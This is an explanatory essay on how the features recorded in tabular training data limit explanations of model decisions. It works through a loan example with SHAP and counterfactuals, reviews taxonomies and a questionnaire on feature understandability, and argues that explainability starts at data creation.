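# How the features in training data limit what people can understand of AI decisions

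## How a model's decision is explained, and where the words come from

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that develops ways to give people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning models. Lenders use such models to decide on loans, doctors use them in diagnosis, and some child-protection agencies use them to choose which families to investigate. The reasons usually consist of items from the data, such as income, age, a test result, or a score from another company. A person can receive correct reasons and still not know what those items mean. Better explanation algorithms may do little about this, so some researchers argue that explainability has to begin when an organisation decides what to record, before anyone trains a model.

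### The table, the model and the people around it

The dataset is usually a table in which each row is one case, such as a past loan applicant. One column holds the label, the outcome to predict, such as whether the lender approved the loan. Every other column is a feature, a recorded property of each case, such as income. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until the features of past cases lead to outputs close to their labels. The trained model then takes the features of a new applicant, whose label nobody knows yet, and produces an output, often a probability.

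Column names play no part in that calculation. *Tabular Data and Terminology*, a set of teaching slides from the University of British Columbia's data-science programme (UBC MDS), shows a table of house sales whose features include "bedrooms" and "sqft_living15". To the model, both are just numbers. A house buyer can reason about "bedrooms" straight away, but would need a data dictionary for "sqft_living15". A data dictionary is a document that explains what each feature means, how it was measured and what its values stand for. Explanations normally refer to columns by the names that the people who built the table chose.

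*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) describes who needs an explanation of a loan model's decisions. The lender's engineers or an outside company build the model. Customer-facing staff run it and pass on the result, following rules set by more senior employees. The applicant is affected by the decision, and a regulator or ombudsman may investigate it later. Their aims can conflict. For example, an applicant may want to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that an applicant who knows too much will game the system.

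Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, group a similar set of people by what they know. Developers have plenty of technical knowledge but know little about the field in which the model will be used. Doctors and bankers know their field well but have little technical knowledge, and patients and customers have little of either. A professional who uses a model's output to make a decision is a decision maker, and a person the decision is about is an affected person. The term "end user" covers both, and neither normally has training in machine learning. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, include the audience in the definition of explainability, because the same details can be clear to one person and useless to another.

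Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They found that the most common users of explanations were machine-learning engineers checking their own models, though loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators received some too. The proportions may well have shifted since then, but the finding helps explain why the methods still often leave the columns undefined, because an engineer who assembled the columns already knows what they mean.

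### A refused loan in numbers

A feature attribution explains a model's output by giving each feature a number for how far it pushed that output up or down. It is what *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls a local explanation, which concerns one decision, such as why a particular application failed, rather than the model's general patterns. Attribution was the most popular technique among the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed, and *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) still describes two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, as the most common in practice.

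Take an invented lender whose model has three features. Income is in thousands of dollars a year. Debt share is the percentage of income that the applicant spends on debt. The "external risk estimate" is a number of points that the lender gets from an outside company (a real lending dataset has a feature of the same name). The model computes

$$\text{score} = -2.8 + 0.02\times\text{income} - 0.04\times\text{debt share} + 0.05\times\text{external risk estimate}$$

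The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of approval, so the approval probability is $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. A score of 0 means 50%, and the lender approves anyone who reaches that. An applicant with average values on all three features scores 0.5, which is 62%. Now someone applies with an income of 40, a debt share of 35 and an external risk estimate of 58. Each contribution is the weight times the distance from the average:

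| Feature | Weight | Average | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($1,000s) | +0.02 | 50 | 40 | −0.2 |
| Debt share (%) | −0.04 | 30 | 35 | −0.2 |
| External risk estimate (points) | +0.05 | 70 | 58 | −0.6 |

The contributions sum to −1.0. The score drops from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability from 62% to 38%, and the lender refuses the loan.

(The contributions add up in log-odds and not in percentage points. A step of 0.2 near the middle of the scale is worth about five points of probability, but a step from 3.0 to 2.8 is worth only one.)

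### Why this is also the SHAP answer

Weight times distance is exactly what the best-known theory of attribution prescribes for a model like this one. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on that result in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

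Write $M$ for the number of features and $S$ for any subset of them. Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the applicant's values for the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

When the applicant's features are revealed one at a time, revealing feature $j$ can change the expected output. The formula averages that change over every possible order. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

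Three features can be ordered in six ways. If the external risk estimate comes first, it lowers the expected score from 0.5 to −0.1. If it comes last, income and debt share have already lowered the score to 0.1, and the estimate lowers it further to −0.5. The change is −0.6 in both cases, and also in the two orders where the estimate comes second, so the average is −0.6, as in the table.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prove the general case. When a model is linear and its features are independent, the best guess for a feature not yet revealed is simply its average. Revealing feature $j$ swaps the average for the actual value, and this moves the output by $\beta_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, where $\beta_j$ is the weight, regardless of what came before. The fractions sum to 1, so this amount is the Shapley value. The starting point is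 the intercept plus the weighted averages, here −2.8 + 1.0 − 1.2 + 3.5 = 0.5. (Lundberg and Lee's corollary for linear models prints the intercept alone as the starting point. That can't be right in general: −2.8 less 1.0 would give this applicant −3.8.)

Shapley values are appealing because they are the only additive attributions with four sensible properties: the contributions add up to the whole gap; features that always contribute equally get equal shares; a feature that never changes the output gets zero; and if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one around a single case, doesn't guarantee these properties. It also makes a different comparison. In Aas and colleagues' example of a driver's risk of crashing, Shapley values explain how the risk differs from that of all licensed drivers,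 while LIME explains how it differs from that of similar drivers.

The problem begins with the assumption that features are independent, which is doubtful even for the invented lender because debt share is debt payments divided by income. Suppose people who earn $40,000 spend an average of 33% of it on debt, rather than 30%. Learning the applicant's income first would then change the expected score by −0.32 instead of −0.2, because a low income would also suggest a higher debt share.

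The problem is worse in real models. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features, so software approximates. Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation, assumes that features are independent. Aas and colleagues compared it with their own version, which allows for dependence, on a mortgage-default model with 28 features. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under their version lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the true values in that case, but their version was more accurate in their simulations.

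### What would have changed the answer

An applicant may care more about what to do next than about how much each feature contributed to the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the features that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different result in future, and they argue that none of these aims requires explaining how the model works internally.

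The score of the applicant above has to rise by 0.5. An external risk estimate of 68 instead of 58 would raise it by that much, since each point adds 0.05. So would an income of $65,000 or a debt share of 22.5%. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the values as little as possible, but ten points of an external estimate and $25,000 have no common unit, and they don't settle how to compare them. They also accept that the smallest change is not always the most useful, and suggest offering several counterfactuals, taking into account which features a person can change.

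Their definition can mislead because it holds all other features constant. The applicant spends $14,000 a year on debt. If income rose and those payments stayed the same, the debt share would also fall, and an income of about $50,500 would be enough. The $65,000 figure describes the model correctly, but it would mislead a borrower by overstating the income they need.

Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for decision makers and affected persons, and SHAP and LIME for developers and auditors. That seems reasonable for the form of the explanation, but a counterfactual uses the same vocabulary as an attribution. "You would have needed an external risk estimate of 68" is shorter than the table, but no easier to understand for someone who doesn't know what the estimate is.

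### Readable models and faithful explanations

A separate explanation is unnecessary if people can read the model itself. Lundberg and Lee grant that the best explanation of a simple model is the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use only such models unless they have a very good reason not to. One of Rudin's examples uses three if-then rules about age and the number of past crimes to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use for the same purpose, has similar accuracy but takes more than 130 inputs, and its workings are secret.

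Rudin mainly objects that explanations added after training can be wrong about the model. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model did. Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If the explanation matches the model in only 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the recipient can't tell which. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. For example, a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, may give outputs that correlate with race. An explanation that imitates those outputs might then give "because this person is black" as the reason.

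This argument applies best to explanations that imitate a model. Exact Shapley values do not, but people may misread what they measure. Rawal and colleagues ran SHAP and their own attribution method on one prediction from a diabetes model. The patient's age raised the predicted risk under SHAP but lowered it under the other method. SHAP measures how the output shifts as a feature moves away from its average, while the other method measures how much knowing the feature helps to predict the output. Both numbers could be accurate, but a patient who saw only one would probably take it as a full account of how age affected the prediction.

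An explanation can also be convincing without being faithful to the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility, and notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through indirect tests because they cannot directly observe how a complex model reaches a decision. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), financial institutions are trying out language models that turn SHAP values into prose for call-centre staff and compliance officers, at the risk that the prose reads well but misrepresents the model.

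*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists faithfulness (under the name "explanation accuracy") separately from a requirement that the intended recipient understand the explanation. The two can conflict, since a full account may be too much for a lay reader and a short one may leave out things that mattered. They don't have to conflict in the loan example, because the model is linear and has only three features, well below the seven or so items that people can keep in mind at once, according to the figure Rudin cites. With independent features, the attribution is exact, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

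Yet the external risk estimate accounts for 0.6 of the 1.0 shortfall between this applicant and the average. The applicant may never have heard of it, and its name is misleading, because a higher "risk estimate" counts in the applicant's favour. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar refusal, where the reasons given are that the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people understand what "income" means. But with "character", as with the external risk estimate, an applicant can't tell whether the recorded value is correct or how to improve it, and checking the arithmetic won't help.

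## What makes a feature understandable

"Character" and the external risk estimate are hard for the loan applicant to understand for different reasons. "Character" is a familiar word with no clear meaning, while the estimate is an unfamiliar number with a misleading name. An organisation that wants to avoid such columns must be able to describe what is wrong with each, and "interpretable", the word researchers normally use, is too vague for that.

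### Ten properties

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) replaces the word "interpretable" with ten properties. The researchers drew these properties from their own projects in child protection, online courses, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring. Many of the paper's examples use an invented model that predicts a car's top speed.

Three of the properties concern the model. A feature is *predictive* if it correlates with the outcome, as horsepower presumably does with speed. It is *model-compatible* if the model can accept it as input without an error. A linear regression can't multiply a weight by "blue", so developers turn the colour column into several true-or-false columns, such as "colour is blue" (one-hot encoding). A feature is *model-ready* if it is in the exact form the developers used in training, which often means they have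 rescaled it as well.

Another three concern the person who reads the explanation:

- A *readable* feature uses words or codes that the user already knows. "Age" and "cm" are readable. "x12" isn't, and neither is "M_miss_DOB", which means that the mother's date of birth is missing.
- A *human-worded* feature has the description that comes most naturally to the user, such as "gender: male" instead of "gender is male: true".
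- An *understandable* feature refers to something in the real world that the user can reason about. MIT's *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, a set of course notes, gives the example of income, which is easier to think about as $50,000 than as a normalised value of 0.67.

The other four can matter to both developers and end users. A feature is *meaningful* if users have reason to believe it is related to the outcome. An *abstract concept* combines several columns by a formula, usually one that experts in the field have written. For example, "participation" in an online course might combine hours of video watched with homework attempts. A feature is *trackable* if the user can connect its value to the raw data behind it, which includes knowing when software has filled a gap with an estimate. It is *simulatable* if the user could recompute the value. Anyone with a daily mileage log can recompute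 "total miles travelled per year", but "yearly miles travelled" is only trackable because it could be a total, an average or a trend.

This is how Zytek and colleagues classify the car's features, leaving out model compatibility and the properties that concern raw data and composites:

| Feature | Readable | Human-worded | Understandable | Meaningful | Predictive | Model-ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
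| Horsepower | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Normalised horsepower | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Colour is blue | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Quality | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x12 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Normalised horsepower contains the same information as horsepower, and some models work better with it, but a horsepower of 0.7 means little to a driver. The entry for "colour is blue" is odd because anyone can reason about whether a car is blue, so the feature should count as understandable by the definition above. The objection seems to be to its clumsy wording, but that is already why it fails to be human-worded.

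Some properties imply others. A human-worded feature is always readable, a simulatable feature is always trackable, and a model-ready feature is always model-compatible. An understandable feature presumably has to be readable too, since nobody can reason about a quantity they can't identify, and the examples in the table fit this. But a readable feature may not be understandable, as with normalised horsepower.

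Developers mostly need the properties that concern the model, because they want to improve it. Decision makers and affected persons care more about the individual case, so they need readable, human-worded and understandable features. Needs also vary among decision makers. The social workers in the child-protection project trusted their own judgement and wanted the model to point out what they had missed, so Zytek and colleagues concluded that the features also had to be meaningful. Surgeons were used to seeing the full patient record and needed simulatable values. Someone who uses a model to learn something new about a field may not need meaningful features at all, because a surprising predictor could be a discovery. These findings come from work with users, mainly decision makers, and not from experiments that varied one property at a time, so what a refused loan applicant needs is partly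 a guess.

### What other researchers have meant

Zytek and colleagues also searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mention both machine learning and "interpretable features", or an equivalent phrase. They found 106, compared with 13,104 that mention machine learning and features in any context. Only 30 of the 106 offered a brief definition or a way of measuring interpretability. Forty-nine claimed that their own method produced interpretable features, but 31 of those gave no concrete definition of the term.

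The definitions that did turn up are easy to meet. Seven papers counted a feature as interpretable if people had selected or designed it, or if it resembled one that people had selected. "Character" would easily meet that definition. Four papers defined interpretable features by contrast with those that a neural network or statistical procedure produces internally, and four tied interpretability to abstract concepts.

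Only one of the 106 papers measured the interpretability of features with users. Yadav and colleagues gave 35 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to work out its value for new data. This is a proper test with right and wrong answers, but it tests whether a feature is simulatable, and a person can apply a formula correctly without understanding what the result means.

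(The search would have missed any study that used other words for the same thing, so the counts describe how machine-learning researchers discuss features and not everything that is known about how people read data.)

### Hard cases

Zytek and colleagues class "log(humidity)" as readable, because people can tell from the name what the developers did to the humidity, but they doubt that it is understandable. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91 and that of 100 is 4.61, and doubling the humidity always adds about 0.69. Someone who learns that the value was 3.91 has to undo the logarithm before they can think about the weather. People can get used to some logarithmic scales, though. Gardeners reason about soil pH without difficulty because they have learned which values suit which plants. The definition covers such cases by making an exception for calculated quantities that people commonly refer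 to.

*A principal component.* Principal component analysis replaces the original columns with new ones, each of which is a weighted sum:

$$\text{PC}_1 = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_p z_p$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_p$ are the original features, usually after rescaling, and the procedure picks the weights that capture the most variation in the data. In Zytek and colleagues' example dataset of forest plots, one plot has a first component of −1.965. If the developers published the weights, anyone could redo the sum, so the component would be simulatable. It still wouldn't be understandable, because foresters have no use for a mixture of elevation, shade and distance from water. The MIT notes illustrate the same point with a decision tree that predicts Californian house prices from principal components. A decision tree is normally one of the easiest models to follow, since each step is a yes-or-no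 question, but the reader learns nothing about houses from questions about principal components.

The car's "quality" is a composite. It has every property in the table above, but it is neither trackable nor simulatable because the user can't tell what went into it, so calling it understandable seems generous. A buyer might take quality to mean reliability when the formula consists mostly of engine size, and could then reason fluently about quality but be wrong about the car. Developers can also use composites to mislead people deliberately. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer who puts race into a broad composite called "socioeconomic factors" so that the explanation never mentions race. A user therefore needs to know at least roughly what a composite contains to understand it.

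Unfamiliar units can make a feature hard to understand. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to rate how understandable the columns of a health dataset were. "Hearing (right)" scored comparatively low, and they suggest that the units may be the reason. Most people know what hearing in the right ear is, but they can't tell from a bare number whether that ear hears well. Another example from the same paper is a "Credit Score" that runs from 18.4 to 118.65. Americans are used to credit scores between 300 and 850, so they would recognise the name but could easily misjudge the value.

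### Understandable to whom

The same health dataset has a column called "Gtp", after a liver enzyme that doctors measure in blood tests. A doctor who knows the abbreviation can read it and reason about the value. Most patients would understand it no better than "x12". Renaming it "liver enzyme level" would make it readable for patients, but they still couldn't say whether a value of 60 was worrying. Showing the normal range next to the value would help.

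Understandability therefore belongs to a feature and an audience together. A loan officer who sees external risk estimates every day may know very well what a 58 means, even though the applicant across the desk has never heard of them. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, conclude that medical explanations for patients need to differ from those for practitioners, and that the people who rate the features should come from the group that will receive the explanations. (They didn't do this in their own study, which was a proof of concept.)

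An average rating over a mixed group can mislead developers. If ten doctors rate "Gtp" at 5 out of 5 and ten patients rate it at 1, the mean is 3, which is wrong for both groups. A developer who relied on it might spell out the enzyme for doctors who already know it, or leave it unexplained for patients.

### Actionable, causal, fair and predictive

Zytek and colleagues leave the properties "actionable" and "causal" out of their taxonomy because they think properties specific to a feature's meaning need a separate discussion. Both are easy to confuse with understandability.

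A feature is actionable if the person can change it. Understandable features aren't always actionable. Age, for example, is very easy to understand, but no applicant can lower theirs. However, a feature is harder to change on purpose if the person doesn't understand it. An applicant might raise an external risk estimate by accident, perhaps by paying some bills on time, but could hardly plan to raise it without knowing what goes into it.

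A causal feature helps bring about the outcome. If the fast cars in a dataset all happened to be red, colour would predict speed, but repainting a car wouldn't make it faster. End users don't always distinguish causal features from those that only predict the outcome. *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, quotes a participant who looked at a feature attribution about health and concluded that "you could target the biggest factors". But changing the feature that most affected the model's output wouldn't necessarily improve anyone's health. Understandable features might make this mistake more tempting, because users can easily think of a reason why such a feature would matter.

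Whether a feature is fair to use is a separate question from whether people understand it. A mortgage applicant who understands "postcode" may still object to a lender using it, for example because it can stand in for race.

Finally, a developer can work out whether a feature is predictive from the data alone. Whether it is understandable or meaningful depends on the users, and a feature can be one without being the other. One expert in the child-protection project understood what it meant for both parents' dates of birth to be missing, but couldn't believe the model's explanation, which implied that this made a child safer.

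### The Feature Understandability Scale

In October 2025, Rossberg and colleagues published a questionnaire that scores each feature on how well people understand it. They define understanding as grasping a concept well enough to explain it adequately to someone else. The questionnaire doesn't test this demanding definition, because respondents only rate how far they agree, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I know what this feature measures". Their revised text from late 2026 gives a definition that fits the questionnaire much better: feature understandability is how far users *perceive* that they can comprehend what a feature means and how it may relate to the outcome.

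The researchers took many of their first statements from existing questionnaires about whole explanations and reworded them to apply to a single feature. Six experts then reviewed the draft. One objected that asking people whether they understand is a circular way to measure understanding, though the word "understand" still appears in two of the final statements for numerical features and four for categorical ones. Five lay people in two focus groups found "trust" and "reasonable" too subjective, and several said they couldn't judge what other people would understand. Another 89 people commented on the wording in a pilot study. That left 22 statements for numerical features, such as debt, and 20 for categorical features, such as academic degree, whose values are named groups.

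In the main survey, 1,440 adults in six English-speaking countries each rated three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending. The nine included credit score, total cholesterol, tumour stage and "recruitment strategy". Each feature received 480 ratings, and the researchers discarded 30 of the 4,320 ratings because of failed attention checks.

They used half of the participants for an exploratory factor analysis. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with certain others, and factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that would account for these patterns. A statement's loading says how closely it goes with a factor. Rossberg and colleagues dropped statements that had no loading above 0.32, or had one on more than one factor, and then removed statements that overlapped in meaning. Eight numerical and nine categorical statements survived,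 in two factors:

| Factor | Numerical features | Categorical features |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and measurement | Understands the units; can tell high values from low; knows what it measures; knows what it represents; could easily find a definition | Understands how the categories were assessed; understands their order; could check which category applies; understands all the possible values; knows what it represents; needs no support |
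| Feature–outcome relation | Should be used to predict the outcome; is important for it; is fair to use | The same three |

The statement about order doesn't suit every categorical feature. One of the nine in the survey was whether a loan was "business or commercial", and those two categories have no obvious order.

In the original analysis, the two factors explain about 64% of the variation in the answers about numerical features. (The original text gives 51%, apparently because of a division by ten instead of by eight, the number of statements.) In the revised analysis, which treats the five possible answers as ordered categories, the factors explain 72%.

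The same two factors were then checked against data from the other half of the participants. The CFI compares the model with one in which all the statements are unrelated. The RMSEA measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and the SRMR measures the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies. McDonald's omega (ω) measures how consistently the statements within a factor measure that factor.

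| Measure | Usual standard | Numerical, 2025 | Numerical, revised | Categorical, 2025 | Categorical, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | at least 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| RMSEA | at most 0.08 | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.079 |
| SRMR | at most 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| ω, understanding and measurement | at least 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| ω, feature–outcome relation | at least 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

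Most of these results are good, but the numerical version misses the RMSEA standard in both analyses, and in the revised one the whole 90% interval, from 0.081 to 0.103, lies above the limit. Rossberg and colleagues attribute this to the small number of degrees of freedom and the five-point answers, and rely on the SRMR instead. That seems reasonable, especially as a single-factor model fits far worse, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Because three ratings from the same person aren't independent, they also repeated the analysis 500 times with one randomly chosen rating per person, and the median loadings moved by 0.02 at most. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether the standard errors and reliability figures are right, and they haven't tested whether people would give the same answers a few weeks later.

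### One score for two questions

The understandability score is the average over all statements and respondents. This averaging is harder to defend than the factors themselves. The first factor is close to what Zytek and colleagues call "understandable", and the second is closer to what they call "meaningful", with fairness added.

Suppose someone knows exactly what a postcode is but strongly objects to lenders using it. They give 5 to the five statements about understanding a numerical feature and 1 to the other three, for an average of 3.5. (A postcode is categorical, but the arithmetic is much the same.) The same person is neutral about whether they understand the external risk estimate but is sure that lenders should use it. They give five 3s and three 5s, for an average of 3.75, so the feature they understand less gets the higher score.

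Rossberg and colleagues reasonably argue that understanding a feature in a prediction task includes understanding why it may be associated with the outcome. But a person can agree that a feature should be used without knowing why it may be associated with the outcome, or know why and still disagree with using it. A focus group member suggested asking about fairness, giving postcodes in mortgage decisions as an example. The researchers declined on the grounds that fairness wasn't part of understanding, but the final questionnaire includes a statement about fairness.

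Raters gave "hearing (right)" a low rating, perhaps because the units puzzled them, or perhaps because they doubted that hearing in one ear has much to do with smoking, which the dataset is used to predict. Clearer units would help only in the first case. Since the two factors correlate at only about 0.5 for numerical features, a separate score for each would be more informative.

### What a self-rating can miss

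The fit and reliability figures all describe how people's answers relate to one another. None of the validation steps compared the answers with a test of whether people understood the feature correctly. An applicant who wrongly assumes that a high external risk estimate means high risk could sincerely agree with "I know what this feature represents", and the questionnaire would record the mistake as understanding.

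People often overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002, cited in the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, 2019). Chromik, Eiband and colleagues observed something similar with SHAP explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). In studies with 40 participants and 107 crowd workers, non-technical users judged their own understanding to be lower after being tested on it. The problem may be worst among the people explanations are meant to help. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes one in which AI novices benefited less from explanations than experts did but were more prone to "illusory satisfaction".

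Explanations that seem easy can also be misleading. In the experiment in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest well, but did poorly on questions about what those explanations left unspecified. A feature name leaves a lot unspecified, such as who took the measurement, when, and what counted.

These studies are about whole explanations, so they don't show how large the error would be for a single feature. If everyone overrated every feature by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, and developers could still use it to choose between features. But the error is probably larger for names that sound familiar. Few people will think they understand "Gtp" when they don't, but it is easy to make that mistake with "quality" or "character".

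Some people may also know they are confused but not want to say so. Rossberg and colleagues mention this and overconfidence as possible reasons for the narrow range of scores in their later survey. People probably feel less pressure to hide their confusion in an anonymous online survey than in a bank, where an applicant may nod along to a reason that makes no sense to them.

A few factual questions would reveal much of what self-ratings miss. For the external risk estimate, a researcher could ask whether 58 is better or worse than 70, who calculates the number, and how an applicant could check whether it is correct. Rossberg and colleagues suggest that future studies of explanations measure objective comprehension. Researchers could do the same for features before anyone builds a model.

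## The argument that explainability must start when data are created

Testing whether people understand a feature is most useful while the organisation can still replace it. In *Creation of User Friendly Datasets*, Chander and Srinivasan (2019) argue that explainability has to begin even earlier, at "the data creation step". They were studying how to explain loan refusals to applicants. Most XAI research focuses on algorithms, they observe, but the data often contain features that end users can't understand "even with the best XAI algorithms". Their examples include "external risk estimate" and "trades with high utilization ratio".

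The paper gets from the observation to the conclusion with a single "thus". Written out in full, the argument needs at least four premises:

1. An explanation of a decision refers to the model's features.
2. People cannot understand an explanation that rests on features they do not understand.
3. An explanation method cannot supply meaning that the data lack.
4. The people who create the data settle which features exist.

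The first three premises, if true, establish the weak conclusion that the data limit how well people can understand a model's decisions, however good the explanation method is. Zytek and colleagues came to the same view through their own projects, and write that "models are only as interpretable as their features". The strong conclusion, that organisations have to address explainability from data creation onwards, doesn't follow even from all four premises, because an early choice may be easy to change later. It also requires that later corrections fail or cost much more.

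(Chander and Srinivasan are less absolute in the body of the paper. They call data "a significant contributor" to the gap between the explanations people get and the ones they want, and they also ask for explanation algorithms designed around users.)

### Explanations that don't list features

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe methods that trace a model's behaviour to its input features, its training data, or components inside the model. A loan applicant has little use for the components, but a lender could use the training data to explain that it refused the application because it had refused a similar one before. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, reviewed this style of explanation and several others. They presented people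 with fictional decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and concluded that there may be no best way to explain such decisions.

Chander and Srinivasan think that a similar case can help an engineer check the model but does little for an applicant. Similar cases are also not a real alternative to features because, as Zytek and colleagues point out, example cases are themselves described by features. Suppose the lender shows the refused applicant a past case with an income of $41,000, a debt share of 34% and an external risk estimate of 57. The two cases are similar because those three numbers are close, so the applicant still doesn't know what the estimate is. A past case conveys more than its features only to a reader who knows more about it than the table contains, such as a doctor who remembers treating the patient.

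Some explanations don't refer to features. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, mentions explanations of what a model can and can't do, who built it, and why. The British data-protection regulator's guidance, ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, likewise treats the rationale for a decision as one of several types of explanation. A lender could tell applicants that it trained the model on its own past loans, checks it every year, and lets staff review refusals. That might help someone decide whether to appeal, but it couldn't explain why any particular application failed, because every applicant would get the same information.

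The premise therefore holds for one kind of explanation, the reasons for an individual decision that a model made from tabular data. Refused applicants usually want this kind, and Rossberg and colleagues note that most explanation methods for such data still depend on referring to features.

### How much a person needs to understand

The best evidence that obscure features hinder understanding comes from the child-protection project. Zytek and colleagues gave social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case and showed them how the features contributed to it. The model was linear, so it was about as simple as it could be, and people had picked its features by hand and described them in ordinary words. Yet the features caused most of the confusion and distrust, while the model and the type of explanation caused much less. The social workers were confused by wording such as "role of child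 is sibling is FALSE", and couldn't see why it should matter that a family received food aid.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) includes a similar requirement in one definition of transparency. Under that definition, every part of a model must have an intuitive explanation, which rules out some models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs.

But people can do some things with a feature they only half understand. Suppose the lender tells the applicant which company calculated the external risk estimate and that higher is better. The applicant could then ask that company for its records, find somebody else's unpaid loan among them, and have the estimate corrected without knowing how the company turns records into points. This works because the records list loans and payments, which the applicant understands. If the company sent only more scores, knowing the source would help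 much less.

Knowing only the direction of a feature's effect seems to help even less. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained models to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. They picked out words whose effect was surprising, such as "problems", which predicts a positive review. They divided 300 people into six groups and gave each group different aids for making sense of the words. Some people saw only a chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. These people judged the direction correctly but didn't find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. These were everyday words, so people would probably learn even less from the direction of a feature they had never heard of.

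So the premise is too strong if "understand" covers everything a person might do with an explanation. An applicant who knows where a value came from can challenge its accuracy, but they need to know what the feature measures to argue that the lender shouldn't use it at all.

### What an explanation method can add

SHAP takes in a model and some numbers. If the invented lender renamed its columns x1, x2 and x3, SHAP would still return −0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. A second lender might have the same model and the same numbers, but with the result of a personality test in the third column. SHAP would return the same values for both lenders, so no one could tell from them whether the applicant failed because of their borrowing or their personality.

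The meaning has to come from somewhere else, most obviously a data dictionary. With an entry for the external risk estimate, software could replace the misleading name with "points from an outside credit company (higher is better)". Without one, a language model could guess a definition from the column's name and values, but a guess based on general knowledge about lending could easily get the direction wrong. Zytek and colleagues say that handwritten definitions can often make a feature readable, trackable or simulatable. But nobody can write a useful definition of "character" if the loan officers who rated it never agreed on what it meant.

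A method can also rank features by the size of their contributions, or leave some out, without knowing what they mean. Leaving out the obscure ones makes the explanation easy to read but can make it misleading. For the refused applicant, it would give only a low income and a high debt share as reasons. Those two lower the score from 0.5 to 0.1, which is still an approval probability of about 52%, so on the stated reasons the lender should have granted the loan. The applicant would also take bad advice from the explanation. If they brought both income and debt share to the average, their score would be −0.1, and the lender would refuse them again.

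The lender could instead spread the missing 0.6 over the other two features, so that the contributions add up to the right total. That would hide the gap and make the explanation even less faithful. (Training a new model without the estimate is different. The explanation would then be faithful, but to a different model, which might make different decisions.)

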